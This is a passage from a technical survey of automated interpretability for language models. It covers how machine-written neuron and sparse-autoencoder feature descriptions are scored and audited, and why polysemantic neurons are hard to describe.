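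The choice of simulator is a bigger problem, because the team had trained it on machine-written descriptions much like the ones in the comparison, and it may have handled that style better than the expert's. The example at the top of the paper suggests this, since its two descriptions would tell a reader nearly the same thing but received different scores. For a neuron that fires on text about reinforcement learning, the automated description was "Technical terms related to reinforcement learning", with three sample terms, and it scored 0.83. The expert wrote "Terms related to reinforcement learning", with a longer list of sample terms, and scored 0.74.

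The team therefore repeated the comparison with a larger Llama model that it had prompted but not fine-tuned. The automated descriptions still scored higher on average, by 0.38 to 0.34, and they scored higher for 65 neurons instead of 75. The same descriptions had averaged 0.61 in the first comparison, so the variance explained fell from about 37% to 14%. The gap between 0.61 and the average of 0.15 for GPT-2 therefore doesn't show that descriptions became four times as good, because the simulator, the subject model and the text all differ.

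Fine-tuning may also have taught the simulator patterns that no person would recognise. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the fine-tuned simulator could give higher scores to descriptions that people find harder to interpret. A trained scorer might also learn to ignore the description and rely on the kind of structural shortcut in evaluation data that *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) investigates. For instance, if most training excerpts contain one striking word that activates the neuron, a simulator could do fairly well by always predicting activity on the most striking word. One way to check for this is to pair each neuron with another neuron's description and see whether the score drops to zero.

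Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, ran this check with a prompted simulator, and mismatched descriptions scored −0.02. They worked on sparse autoencoder (SAE) features and got a different result for human descriptions, which had a median simulation score of 0.36 on 100 features, against about 0.30 for descriptions by Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. People and models did about equally well on the team's cheaper scoring methods. Together, the two studies support the claim that language models describe a unit's activity about as well as a careful person working quickly, but they don't establish that models do it better.

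### Detection and fuzzing

An SAE feature is zero on nearly all tokens, so a description mostly needs to indicate whether the feature fires at all. Paulo and colleagues therefore based their cheaper methods on a simpler task than the simulator's. They treated a description as a classifier that separates text on which the feature fires from other text.

In detection scoring, a language model reads the description and five excerpts, then decides whether the feature fires anywhere in each excerpt. If the description is "Words related to American football positions, specifically the tight end position", the scorer should pick an excerpt about the tight end Rob Gronkowski and reject one about the names of months in *The Lord of the Rings*. The scorer doesn't have to find the exact token, so a description can score well even if it identifies only the right kind of passage.

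In fuzzing scoring, some tokens in each excerpt are marked, and the scorer decides whether they are the ones the feature fires on. For example, the marked tokens might be "tight end" in a correct excerpt and "about" in an incorrect one. This tests whether the description identifies the right tokens.

EleutherAI, the research group behind the method, published a first version a few months before the paper. For detection in that version, the team drew 50 activating excerpts, five from each tenth of the feature's activation range, and 20 random excerpts on which the feature did not fire. The score is the balanced accuracy, the average of the scorer's success rates on the two groups. If the scorer accepts 40 of the 50 activating excerpts and rejects 18 of the 20 random ones, the score is (0.8 + 0.9)/2 = 0.85. A scorer that accepts everything gets 0.5, the same as guessing.

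Both methods need far fewer tokens than simulation, because the scorer gives one answer per excerpt instead of one per token. Paulo and colleagues estimated the cost of scoring 100,000 features on 100 excerpts each:

| Scoring method | Llama 70B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | $588 | $5,500 |
| Fuzzing | $676 | $6,200 |
| Simulation, all tokens in one run | $3,600 | $31,500 |
| Simulation, one token at a time | $18,700 | $219,100 |

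With the same scorer, detection and fuzzing are at least five times cheaper than simulation, and about 30 times cheaper where researchers can't get the token probabilities needed to simulate a whole excerpt in one run. Larger reported savings also include the effect of switching to a cheaper model. EleutherAI estimated that describing and scoring 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) attributes a 150-fold saving to the pipeline, which matches the Llama estimate.

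Fuzzing and detection, which need less compute than simulation, match human ratings reasonably well. When people rated how well 81 descriptions fitted their excerpts, their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing, 0.60 with simulation and 0.59 with detection. The team also tried a method that needs even less compute, which turns the description and the excerpts into vectors and measures their similarity, but its correlation with the ratings was only 0.32.

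Scores for the same description can differ widely. The description "URLs or hyperlinks containing query parameters" scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation. The fuzzing scorer only had to tell marked links from marked words that weren't links, whereas the simulator had to predict which parts of a link would activate the feature. Another description, "Verbs that link a subject to additional information", scored 0.9 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection. With it, the scorer could recognize the right tokens when they were marked, but the description was too vague to pick out the right passages because nearly every passage has such verbs.

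Neither method is good at catching descriptions that are slightly too broad. EleutherAI describes a feature that fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word stop" is too broad, but few random excerpts contain "stop", so the scorer rarely accepts one by mistake. Simulation on mostly activating text has the same weakness. In the early experiments, the fuzzing scorer also failed to recognise wrongly marked excerpts, even though the marks were on random tokens.

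### Describing the whole range of activations

Cheap scoring let researchers test descriptions on weak activations as well as strong ones. Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions written only from the excerpts that activate a feature most strongly become less accurate as the activation gets weaker. From the top excerpts for one feature, the explainer described buffers that separate or protect things. Excerpts from the whole range of activation strengths also included Civil War buffs and the television character Buffy. A description written from these scored 0.93 on detection, compared with 0.74 for the first description.

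A wider sample can also make the description worse. Another feature's top exemplars were clearly about food and leftovers, and the description based on them scored 0.89. When the explainer was given excerpts from the whole range, it wrote a vague sentence about prepositions and articles that scored 0.54, barely above chance. But the wider sample was slightly better overall, with a median fuzzing score of 0.77 against 0.73 for the top exemplars.

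This approach has since become common. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) groups excerpts by activation strength, marks the active tokens and has Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small model from Google, write a description of at most 20 words. To check the description, the same model predicts which strength group each of 50 excerpts belongs to.

The wider test gives a much less favourable result for neurons than Transluce's did. Paulo and colleagues applied their pipeline to the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B, a model from the family Choi and colleagues had described, and counted a neuron as active on a token only if it was among the 32 most active there. The median scores were 0.55 for fuzzing and 0.53 for detection, while random descriptions scored 0.51 on both. SAE features of the same model scored about 0.8.

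Much of the difference probably comes from the test excerpts. Transluce scored its descriptions mostly on top-activating text, while the EleutherAI team drew excerpts evenly from all ten levels of activation. A neuron whose strongest activations are all on text about reinforcement learning may respond more weakly to many other things. Transluce also kept the best of 25 candidate descriptions and used a simulator trained for the task. Its high scores are therefore evidence that many neurons have a recognisable pattern in their strongest activations, but not that the descriptions cover most of what the neurons respond to. Choi and colleagues at Transluce noticed "bible" neurons that fired on text unrelated to the Bible, and warned that some behaviours they wanted to explain depended on weaker activations.

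### Explainers that run their own experiments

All these explainers work from a fixed set of excerpts. A person who suspected that a neuron fired only on "can't" would write sentences with "won't" and "don't" and check whether it fired on those too. OpenAI's revision step ran this kind of test once per description, and newer systems repeat it in a loop.

*SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents a system in which GPT-5 proposes several descriptions of an SAE feature, writes a test sentence for each, reads the feature's actual activation on it, and then accepts, rejects or rewrites the description. Neuronpedia's description of one feature was "English negative contractions using 'n't'". The feature did not activate on the system's test sentences with "won't" and "don't", so the system narrowed the description to "can't".

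*SAGE* compared its method with Neuronpedia's one-step method, using GPT-5 for both, on ten features from each of four layers in three models. Averaged over the twelve layers, the correlation between predicted and real activations was 0.71 for *SAGE* and 0.64 for Neuronpedia. The gap was larger when GPT-5 had to use a description to write new sentences that strongly activate the feature, which succeeded 59% of the time with *SAGE*'s descriptions and 30% with Neuronpedia's. This second test favours *SAGE* because it resembles what the system does while revising its descriptions. But it also helps detect descriptions that are too broad, since these lead to sentences that don't activate the feature. Tests on existing excerpts often miss this mistake.

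*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) uses a similar loop with matched pairs of prompts, where one prompt in each pair should activate the feature and the other should not. In one case, the original description was about technology and troubleshooting, and the revised one added that the text was in informal French. The loop takes 13 language-model calls per feature instead of one. With GPT-4o-mini, this costs $0.0061 per feature, about 34 times as much as a single description.

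A revised description ranked first for 64% of features with GPT-4o-mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. These figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because up to four revised descriptions are ranked against one original. If all five were equally good, a revised one would rank first 80% of the time by chance. The Gemini and Claude results are close to that, and the GPT-4o-mini result is well below it. With GPT-4o-mini, the original description ranked first more often than the revision from any single round.

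The same system also worked on neurons, though in an unusual model. The model's developers had forced most of its weights to zero during training, which makes each neuron easier to interpret. Predictions of how 14 neurons would respond to new prompts, based on the system's descriptions, were correct 75% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Without being told where to look, the system also found two of four neurons that researchers had identified by hand.

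Letting an agent run its own experiments doesn't always improve its explanations. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), Haklay, Prakash and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.1 tools for intervening on a model and had it explain the roles of attention heads and MLP layers in six published circuits. Claude made about 14 tool calls per component, but its explanations matched the published ones no better than those it wrote in one pass from a fixed set of results. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), agents have also gained no clear advantage from activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about activations.

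Haklay and colleagues also found that the published explanations were an unreliable standard. Researchers had labelled one attention head a "previous-token" head, but in a sample of ordinary text it attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time. Claude also appeared to have memorized at least one of the published circuits from its training data, so matching the human answer did not always mean it had worked that answer out.

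Running experiments is clearly better than reading exemplars, because it gives the explainer real activations that can contradict its description. But a language model still chooses the experiments and usually makes the final judgement. *DECODE* (2026) warns that errors in that judgement can go unnoticed, and that a single score doesn't show whether the description, the scorer or the unit is at fault. It proposes comparing several independently written descriptions and treating agreement as a sign of reliability. However, models with similar training could still produce the same wrong description.

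## Testing whether a description is true of its neuron

A description can score well on a handful of excerpts and still be wrong about other text. In 2023, Jing Huang, Atticus Geiger and colleagues looked for such errors in OpenAI's published descriptions of GPT-2 XL neurons. Their paper, *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, uses two tests. The first checks whether neurons fire as described, using only neurons with very high simulation scores, where one would expect the fewest mistakes. The second changes neurons' activations to find out whether the model uses those neurons as their descriptions suggest.

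### Precision and recall

Huang and colleagues read a description as the claim that the neuron fires on all strings of text that fit the description and on no others. If $S_E$ is the set of strings that fit description $E$, and $a(q)$ is the neuron's activation on string $q$, the claim is

$$a(q) > 0 \quad \text{if and only if} \quad q \in S_E$$

For "years between 2000 and 2003", $S_E$ contains both the four years and phrases such as "the year before 2002". The set is infinite, so a test can only use a sample of it.

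The team drew 300 neurons at random from the roughly 1,700 whose descriptions had scored at least 0.8, and built two sets of sentences for each. For the first set, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit the description and wrote a sentence around each one. The neuron should fire on all of these sentences. For the second set, the team searched a large corpus for strings on which the neuron fires, and GPT-3.5 judged whether each string fit the description. The team then checked the sentences by hand, found more than 95% of them valid, and removed the rest, along with any ambiguous cases.

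Precision is the share of fitting strings on which the neuron fires, and recall is the share of the strings it fires on that fit the description:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|\{q \in S_E : a(q) > 0\}|}{|\{q \in S_E\}|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|\{q \in S_E : a(q) > 0\}|}{|\{q : a(q) > 0\}|}$$

Here $q$ ranges over the test strings. A description has lower precision if it is too broad and lower recall if it is too narrow. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either one is low.

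On average, precision was 0.64, recall 0.50 and F1 0.56. The neurons did not fire on about a third of the strings that fit their descriptions, and half of the strings they fired on did not fit. The descriptions captured something about their neurons, since descriptions paired with random neurons had an average F1 of 0.00. But the neurons tested were among the best-described 0.6% in GPT-2 XL.

Some of the mistakes show what the explainer had missed. One neuron had the description "days of the week", but it also fired on "Google" and "Facebook" when the word "on" came before them, and the days it didn't fire on had no "on" before them. Exemplars full of phrases like "on Wednesday" would fit the description whether or not the neuron needed the "on". Another neuron, supposedly for small or minor changes, fired about as strongly on "major", "significant" and "enormous". Of 100 descriptions with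 recall errors that the team read, at least six involved opposites of this kind. In most of the others, the neuron also fired on a second, coherent kind of text unrelated to the description. Descriptions of a word's form, such as its spelling, had a precision of 0.78, against 0.62 for the rest.

### Is "all and only" too strict?

One can object that OpenAI never claimed this much. Bills and colleagues' claim about high-scoring descriptions covers only a neuron's strongest activations. It implies that text which strongly activates the neuron usually fits the description, but not that all fitting text activates the neuron. The audit also counts any activation above zero as firing, but rounding would have turned the faintest activations into zeros in GPT-4's prompt, so a description could be right about everything GPT-4 was shown and still have low recall.

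The audit includes a partial check on this, because Huang and colleagues also fitted a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts from a neuron's activation whether a string fits the description. With a single neuron, fitting the probe amounts to choosing a better threshold than zero. If faint activations were the main problem, F1 should have risen a lot, but it rose only from 0.56 to 0.60. Raising the threshold also can't improve precision, because a neuron that doesn't fire on "Thursday" at a threshold of zero won't fire on it at a higher one.

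The objection is fair to OpenAI, because the audit doesn't refute its stated claim, but it doesn't help people who use the descriptions. Someone who sees a neuron described as "days of the week" will expect it to fire on the word "Thursday".

Descriptions often leave unclear what fits them. More than 30% of OpenAI's descriptions contain the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items", which might cover all Italian food or only pizza toppings. Another description, "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", doesn't specify whether the neuron should fire on a question mark. In conversation, a follow-up question would clear this up. Huang and colleagues suggest that a programming language might be better for writing explanations because its meaning is fixed. Explanations written this way would be testable, but they would lose much of the appeal of ordinary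 descriptions, which anyone can read.

### How a high score can hide an error

Among the 300 neurons, the correlation between F1 and simulation score was −0.1, so a higher score did not indicate a more accurate description. But all 300 had scores between 0.8 and 1, and a correlation within such a narrow band is weak evidence about the whole range. A description that scored 0.9 may well be more accurate than one that scored 0.1. The result does undermine using the score to pick out the very best descriptions.

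Huang and colleagues explain the mismatch with an example. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000", but its description is "year 2000 and 2001". Half of the description is wrong, so its precision is 0.5. OpenAI's score used ten excerpts, of which five were top-activating and five random. The top-activating ones contain "2000", and the description predicts those activations correctly. The error will come to light only if "2001" turns up in the test. If a fraction $p$ of all excerpts contain it, the chance that at least one of the five random excerpts does is

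$$1 - (1 - p)^5 \approx 5p$$

With $p$ at 0.1%, that is about 0.5%. In the other 99.5% of cases the description can get a perfect score. It would take about 690 random excerpts to have an even chance of catching the mistake. This argument ignores top-activating excerpts that mention both years, which must occur fairly often with neighbouring years but would make little difference for most pairs of rare strings. The first test avoids the problem by sampling from the description instead of the corpus. Half of the strings it generates for this description would be "2001", and the neuron would fail on all of them.

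Whether such an error matters depends on what the description is for. If "2001" appears in one excerpt out of a thousand, the faulty description still predicts the neuron's activity correctly on nearly all ordinary text. The 0.64 weights every listed string equally, so it doesn't estimate how often a description misleads in normal use. An auditor who wants to know how a model behaves in unusual situations has more reason to worry, because the score does almost nothing to rule out errors on rare strings.

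### Which measures catch a description that is too broad

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, by Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, generalises this argument into two tests for any scoring method. Both start with a unit whose correct concept is known and a list of the inputs that contain the concept. The missing labels test removes a random half of the inputs from the list, which imitates a description that is too narrow. The extra labels test adds random inputs until the list is twice as long, which imitates a description that is too broad. A sound measure should score both altered lists lower than the correct one. In the paper, a measure passes if the score drops by more than 0.001 (on a scale from 0 to 1) for over 90% of units.

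In the paper's example of how a measure can fail, a vision neuron fires on pets, and the test images show two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of images that both show the concept and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do either.

| Description | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
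| pet (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If a neuron responds to pets, the description "animal" scores as well as "pet" on recall, and "dog" scores as well as "pet" on precision. In the most common kind of human check, people look at a neuron's top-activating inputs and decide whether the description fits them. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that this measures only recall, so descriptions that are too broad tend to pass.

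Only five of the 18 measures passed both tests: ordinary correlation, cosine similarity, F1, IoU and AUPRC (the area under the precision–recall curve). Correlation passes only when the test inputs are a random sample. On OpenAI's mixture of top-activating and random text, it fails the extra labels test because the score drops for only 60% of real units. Oikarinen and colleagues give this as the reason descriptions with very high scores did so poorly in the Stanford audit.

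The problem arises with units that fire rarely. Suppose a neuron fires on one excerpt in 1,000, and its description fits that excerpt and one other. The F1 score is 0.67, which correctly reflects the description's error. Balanced accuracy, the measure in EleutherAI's first version of detection scoring, averages the accuracy on the activating excerpt (100%) with the accuracy on the rest (998 out of 999), giving an almost perfect 0.9995. For units that fire on more than 10% of inputs, every measure except recall passed the extra labels test, but few units in a language model are that active.

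The errors in real descriptions are not random, since a description that is too broad usually names a wider category, such as "animals" for a neuron that fires on dogs. The paper repeats the extra labels test with such categories and gets essentially the same results. It also tests how reliably each measure ranks correct descriptions above incorrect ones for units whose function is known, such as those in the last layer of an image classifier. On a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing gets about 0, ordinary correlation averaged 0.88, while correlation on the top-and-random mixture averaged 0.66.

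Plain random sampling is therefore the better choice, but it takes a lot of computation. If a neuron fires on one excerpt in 1,000, a simulator has to process about 20,000 excerpts to cover 20 that activate it. Generating new text from the description takes much less computation but has the opposite bias. If a neuron fires on all negative contractions and its description is "can't", every generated sentence will contain "can't" and activate the neuron, so the test will miss that it also fires on "won't". Oikarinen and colleagues conclude that one shouldn't rely on generated inputs alone. The Stanford team's first test combines generated inputs with strings from a corpus search, which covers both kinds of error.

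### Swapping activations between prompts

A neuron can carry information that the model never uses. The second Stanford test is meant to detect this by moving a neuron's activation from one prompt to another. Huang and colleagues illustrate the test with the prompt "The year after Y is", which a capable model completes with the next year.

First, run the model on a source prompt, "The year after 2000 is", and record the neuron's activation. Then run it on a base prompt, "The year after 2023 is", but replace the neuron's activation with the recorded one and leave everything else to proceed as usual. If the neuron is what tells the model which year it has read, the model should now answer 2001. If it still answers 2024, the neuron doesn't play that role in this task. Writing $M(s)$ for the model's answer to source $s$, and $M_{a \leftarrow a(s)}(b)$ for its answer to base $b$ with the swapped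 activation, the neuron passes on a pair of prompts when

$$M_{a \leftarrow a(s)}(b) = M(s)$$

The success rate is the share of pairs on which this holds. The team chose six concepts that together cover about 80,000 of OpenAI's descriptions, or 27%, and wrote two tasks for each. They used only prompts that GPT-2 XL could already complete correctly.

| Concept | Share of descriptions | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
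| Numbers | 13% | converting miles to kilometres; comparing two years |
| Verbs | 9% | matching the tense; whether a verb takes an object |
| Locations | 4% | naming a country's capital; naming a landmark's city |
| Names of people | 1% | choosing "he" or "she"; recalling a person's office |
| Time expressions | 0.3% | matching the tense; naming the next day |
| Plurals | 0.1% | verb agreement; pronoun agreement |

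For each task, they made 256 pairs of prompts. They ranked the neurons by how confidently GPT-4's descriptions linked them to the concept, by how closely their activations tracked the concept's tokens in the test prompts, or at random. They then swapped groups of neurons, ranging from the top 1% of each ranking to all of them.

Using GPT-4's descriptions to rank neurons for editing worked about as well as choosing neurons at random on most tasks. The exception was numbers, where the descriptions worked better. Ranking neurons by their activations worked far better than either method, including on numbers.

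The comparison with the third group is somewhat unfair, because the team picked those neurons using the same prompts on which it tested them. But it shows that GPT-2 XL has neurons that matter for these tasks and that the descriptions mostly failed to identify them. The effect was strongest in the first layer, where it took the best 20% of neurons, or 1,280, to account for 80% of the effect. In the middle and later layers, swaps had an effect only when the team made them in several consecutive layers at once. The team found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the model's answer in the expected way.

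That last finding is weaker evidence against the descriptions than it may seem, because a neuron might be one of many that carry the same information. If 50 neurons help to represent the year and the experimenter swaps one, the other 49 still represent 2023, and the model will answer 2024 even though the swapped neuron normally contributes to the answer. The probe results are consistent with this explanation. Sixteen neurons with descriptions close to the one under test predicted the concept with an F1 of 0.73, but 16 random neurons from the same layer reached 0.69, so some information about most concepts seems to be spread across the layer. Redundancy can't explain the result for groups, though. If the descriptions had correctly identified the 50 neurons, swapping them together should have worked better than swapping 50 at random.

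The swap is also a stricter test than many descriptions require. Suppose a neuron fires at exactly the same strength on every year. "Years" describes it perfectly, but its activation is the same in both prompts, so swapping it changes nothing. The team filled both prompts with strings that fit the concept, so a neuron could pass only if its activation also distinguished one year from another. Swapping between a prompt with a year and a prompt without one would better test whether the model uses the neuron to detect years. OpenAI had said that its method left out downstream effects, and later researchers began to write descriptions of those effects directly.

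### The same unit on different text

Every description depends on the collection of text that supplied its exemplars. Two years before OpenAI's project, *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) showed how much this can matter. The paper studied BERT, an earlier Google language model, and used "neurons" to mean the 768 entries of the vector that BERT's last layer produces for a sentence. These are closer to entries of the residual stream than to MLP neurons.

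For unit 221, the top sentences from a set of Quora questions were all about the meaning of songs. In a set of Wikipedia passages, the top sentences were about historical events and began with a date. In a collection of novels, they described people taking something out of a pocket or briefcase. Someone who saw only one of these sets would have written a confident description that failed on the other two. Across four datasets, the team found an average of 2.5 different patterns per unit.

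The patterns were real. Annotators looked at groups of ten sentences without knowing whether a group was top-activating or random. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the groups of a unit's top-activating sentences, and in 14% of the groups of random sentences. But they also both found one in 82% of the groups of top-activating sentences for a random direction, which is an arbitrary weighted mixture of all 768 entries.

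Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute much of this to the geometry of BERT's vectors. Sentences with similar meanings lie close together, so the ten sentences furthest along any direction are likely to be near each other and share some feature. Each dataset also occupies its own region of the space, so the top sentences form a different cluster in each dataset. A clear pattern among the top sentences is therefore poor evidence that a unit represents that pattern.

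MLP neurons may be less prone to the illusion, since the activation function acts on each of them separately, which it doesn't do for the entries in BERT's output vector. The team looked only informally at earlier layers and didn't test MLP neurons. But whatever the unit, a description written from one kind of text needs testing on another. OpenAI took its exemplars and test excerpts from the same training corpus, so its scores couldn't reveal this kind of failure. Transluce's exemplars were more varied, but its test excerpts came from the same mixture of text.

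Descriptions of neurons in image models also depend on the exemplars. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that fires on cartons but is labeled "cat" because the pictures of cartons often have cats in them. Showing the explainer similar images on which the neuron does not fire led it to propose more specific descriptions. These images resemble the counterexamples in OpenAI's revision step, except that the explainer sees them from the start.

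### Descriptions of random networks

If descriptions reveal what a model has learned, they should score much worse on a model that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using the Pythia models, open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They made several random versions of each model, including the model at the start of its training and others with new random weights that had the same average and spread as the trained ones. They trained sparse autoencoders on every version, had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model describe 100 features from each autoencoder, and scored the descriptions mainly by fuzzing.

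For the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. The trained version scored higher in the smallest models, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. Heap and colleagues note that earlier work on one-layer transformers had also found a clear difference. A further control, which gave every token a new random vector each time it appeared, scored close to chance, so the method can detect some differences.

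Descriptions of features in random networks can be accurate. A random network still turns the same word into the same vector each time, so an autoencoder can find a feature that fires on one word, and "the word 'because'" would be an accurate description of it. Heap and colleagues measured how many different tokens activate each feature. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, as expected if they represented more abstract ideas. Features in the later layers of the random models mostly still responded to one token or a few.

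This doesn't affect the accuracy of individual descriptions, but it changes what can be concluded from an average score. A high average shows that a model's units respond to recognisable things in the text, which they already do to some extent before training. The experiment used autoencoder features, so it doesn't show how OpenAI's neuron descriptions would do. The 2023 project's closest equivalent to this control was the lookup table that ignored context.

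### Do newer descriptions pass?

Scores have risen since 2023, but mostly on tests with the weakness described above. Transluce, for example, chose among its descriptions using excerpts weighted even more heavily towards strong activations than OpenAI's. Paulo and colleagues got near-chance scores for Llama neurons across the whole range of activations, which supports the Stanford audit's conclusion with a different method and a newer model.

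Part of the reason may be the neurons themselves. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), which covers work Anthropic first released in 2024, compares 100 random MLP neurons with 100 random autoencoder features from Claude 3 Sonnet. Claude 3 Opus, a strong explainer, described both and predicted their activations on new text. Its predictions were significantly better for the features, which were also rated separately as responding more specifically to their concepts.

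Evaluation has also become broader. *FADE* (2025) combines four measures that cover how a unit responds to the concept in its description, how good the description is, and what causal role the unit has in the model's output. It concludes that methods built around a single measure such as simulation often produce incomplete or misleading descriptions, though larger explainers and more examples in the prompt help. In a November 2025 survey of the field, Feldhus and Kopf see such combinations becoming standard, but write that most automated measures are still correlational. They call for stress tests on adversarial and unfamiliar text.

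In *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) set an even harder test by running a model on activations predicted from descriptions. They first replaced one MLP in a language model with a transcoder, a wider network that imitates the MLP's output but has only a few units active at a time. A language model then described the transcoder's units, and a simulator predicted each unit's activation from its description and the surrounding text. These predictions replaced the real activations. The model's next-token predictions worsened about as much as if the transcoder's output had been set to zero. A sparse autoencoder in the same layer gave similar results.

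OpenAI's ablation check replaced one neuron at a time, but small errors add up when replacing a whole layer. Suppose a transcoder has 30,000 units, of which 50 are active on a given token. If the simulator wrongly switches on just 1% of the inactive ones, it adds about 300 false activations to the 50 real ones. A description can therefore be right about a unit 99% of the time and still be far too inaccurate to replace it. Paulo and Belrose conclude that doing much better than zero would take more detailed explanations.

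## Neurons that respond to several unrelated things

Many neurons respond to several unrelated kinds of text. Researchers call these neurons polysemantic, and call neurons that respond to a single concept monosemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, Korean text and HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a website). A description that names only one of these has low recall, and a phrase vague enough to cover all four has low precision. A list of all four would be accurate, but the top exemplars used to write the description may show only one kind.

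### Three concepts in two neurons

The most common explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over several neurons. Each concept then has its own direction in activation space, a particular mixture of neuron activations.

Suppose a layer has only two neurons but has to represent three concepts. It could represent Korean text with the activations (1, 0), HTTP requests with (0, 1) and citations with (0.7, 0.7). A later layer can still tell the three apart if each of its neurons takes a weighted sum of the two activations $n_1$ and $n_2$, subtracts a threshold where necessary, and turns negative results into zero:

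| Text contains | $n_1$ | $n_2$ | Korean detector: ReLU($n_1 - n_2$) | HTTP detector: ReLU($n_2 - n_1$) | Citation detector: ReLU($0.7n_1 + 0.7n_2 - 0.7$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| HTTP request | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Citation | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.28 |
| Korean and HTTP request | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |

Neuron 1 fires on Korean text and citations, and neuron 2 fires on HTTP requests and citations, so both are polysemantic. The layer represents citations, although neither neuron is devoted to them. As the last row shows, when Korean text and an HTTP request occur together, the later layer wrongly detects a citation and misses both the Korean text and the request. The arrangement therefore works well only if the concepts are sparse, meaning that each is absent most of the time and they rarely occur together.

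In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed that small networks learn such arrangements in training. They trained a network to store five concepts of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the concepts were usually present, the network kept only the two most important. When each concept was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, and at 90% it stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon.

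Larger layers have room for many more concepts. At most $n$ directions in an $n$-dimensional space can be exactly perpendicular, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with $n$, so two concepts need not interfere much. Elhage and colleagues still considered it very unclear how far their results extend to real networks. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) argues that rare concepts are the natural candidates for superposition, while frequent or safety-critical ones may need directions with less interference. That would help auditors, but a dangerous behaviour could easily be rare, which would make it a candidate for superposition too.

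### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) points out that superposition may cause only some polysemantic neurons. The survey *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) cites a mathematical proof that random starting weights can produce polysemantic neurons even in a network with more neurons than concepts.

Bricken and colleagues give an example in which training favours a polysemantic neuron. Suppose every text contains exactly one of four equally common concepts, A to D, and each concept has its own correct next token. The model has a single neuron, which either fires or doesn't. The model's loss is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability it gives to the correct token.

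If the neuron fires only on A, the model is certain about A and has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always has to guess between two tokens:

$$\text{A only: } \tfrac{1}{4}\cdot 0 + \tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82 \qquad\qquad \text{A and B: } \ln 2 \approx 0.69$$

Training would favour the polysemantic neuron because it has the lower loss, even though one neuron can't hold concepts in superposition. The team also trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which ruled out superposition. Individual neurons could still be polysemantic. OpenAI had found higher simulation scores in models with sparser activations, but this result suggests that sparsity alone won't give every neuron a single meaning.

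### A single concept without a name

A neuron can also be hard to describe because it responds to a single concept that people have no word for. Elhage and colleagues imagine that AlphaFold, a model that predicts protein shapes, has discovered an important chemical structure that people don't yet understand. Writing several descriptions helps with a polysemantic neuron, but if a neuron responds to an unnamed concept, each description would cover only part of the concept.

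It can be difficult to tell whether a neuron responds to one thing or to several unrelated things. GPT-4 described the GPT-2 neuron that fires when a pattern breaks by listing three unrelated kinds of words. That description would make the neuron look polysemantic, although it responds to a single concept.

Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, propose a test that doesn't require a description. A judge sees five excerpts, four of which activate a unit, and picks the one that doesn't. On 105 SAE features, people chose correctly 64% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. If people do well on a unit whose descriptions all score badly, the unit probably responds to a recognisable concept that is hard to put into words.

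Poor results on this test are more ambiguous. Four excerpts that activate a polysemantic neuron may have nothing in common, so the fifth wouldn't stand out. The same would happen if a neuron responded to a single concept that people couldn't recognise.

### Writing several descriptions

One way to deal with a polysemantic neuron is to keep it as the unit of analysis and describe each of its meanings separately. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) divides this work among four language-model agents. The first reads the neuron's top exemplars and writes long explanations that include every plausible pattern. The second splits these into single conditions, such as "This neuron activates when it encounters the symbol '#'". The third groups conditions with similar meanings and keeps the most typical one from each group. The fourth rewrites each remaining condition for up to five rounds,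 with eight candidates per round, and keeps the version with the highest simulation score.

The team applied this to four layers in each of three models and chose the 200 neurons in each layer that were active most often. Averaged over the four layers, the results were:

| Subject model | Descriptions per neuron | Score without rewriting | Score with rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.9 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
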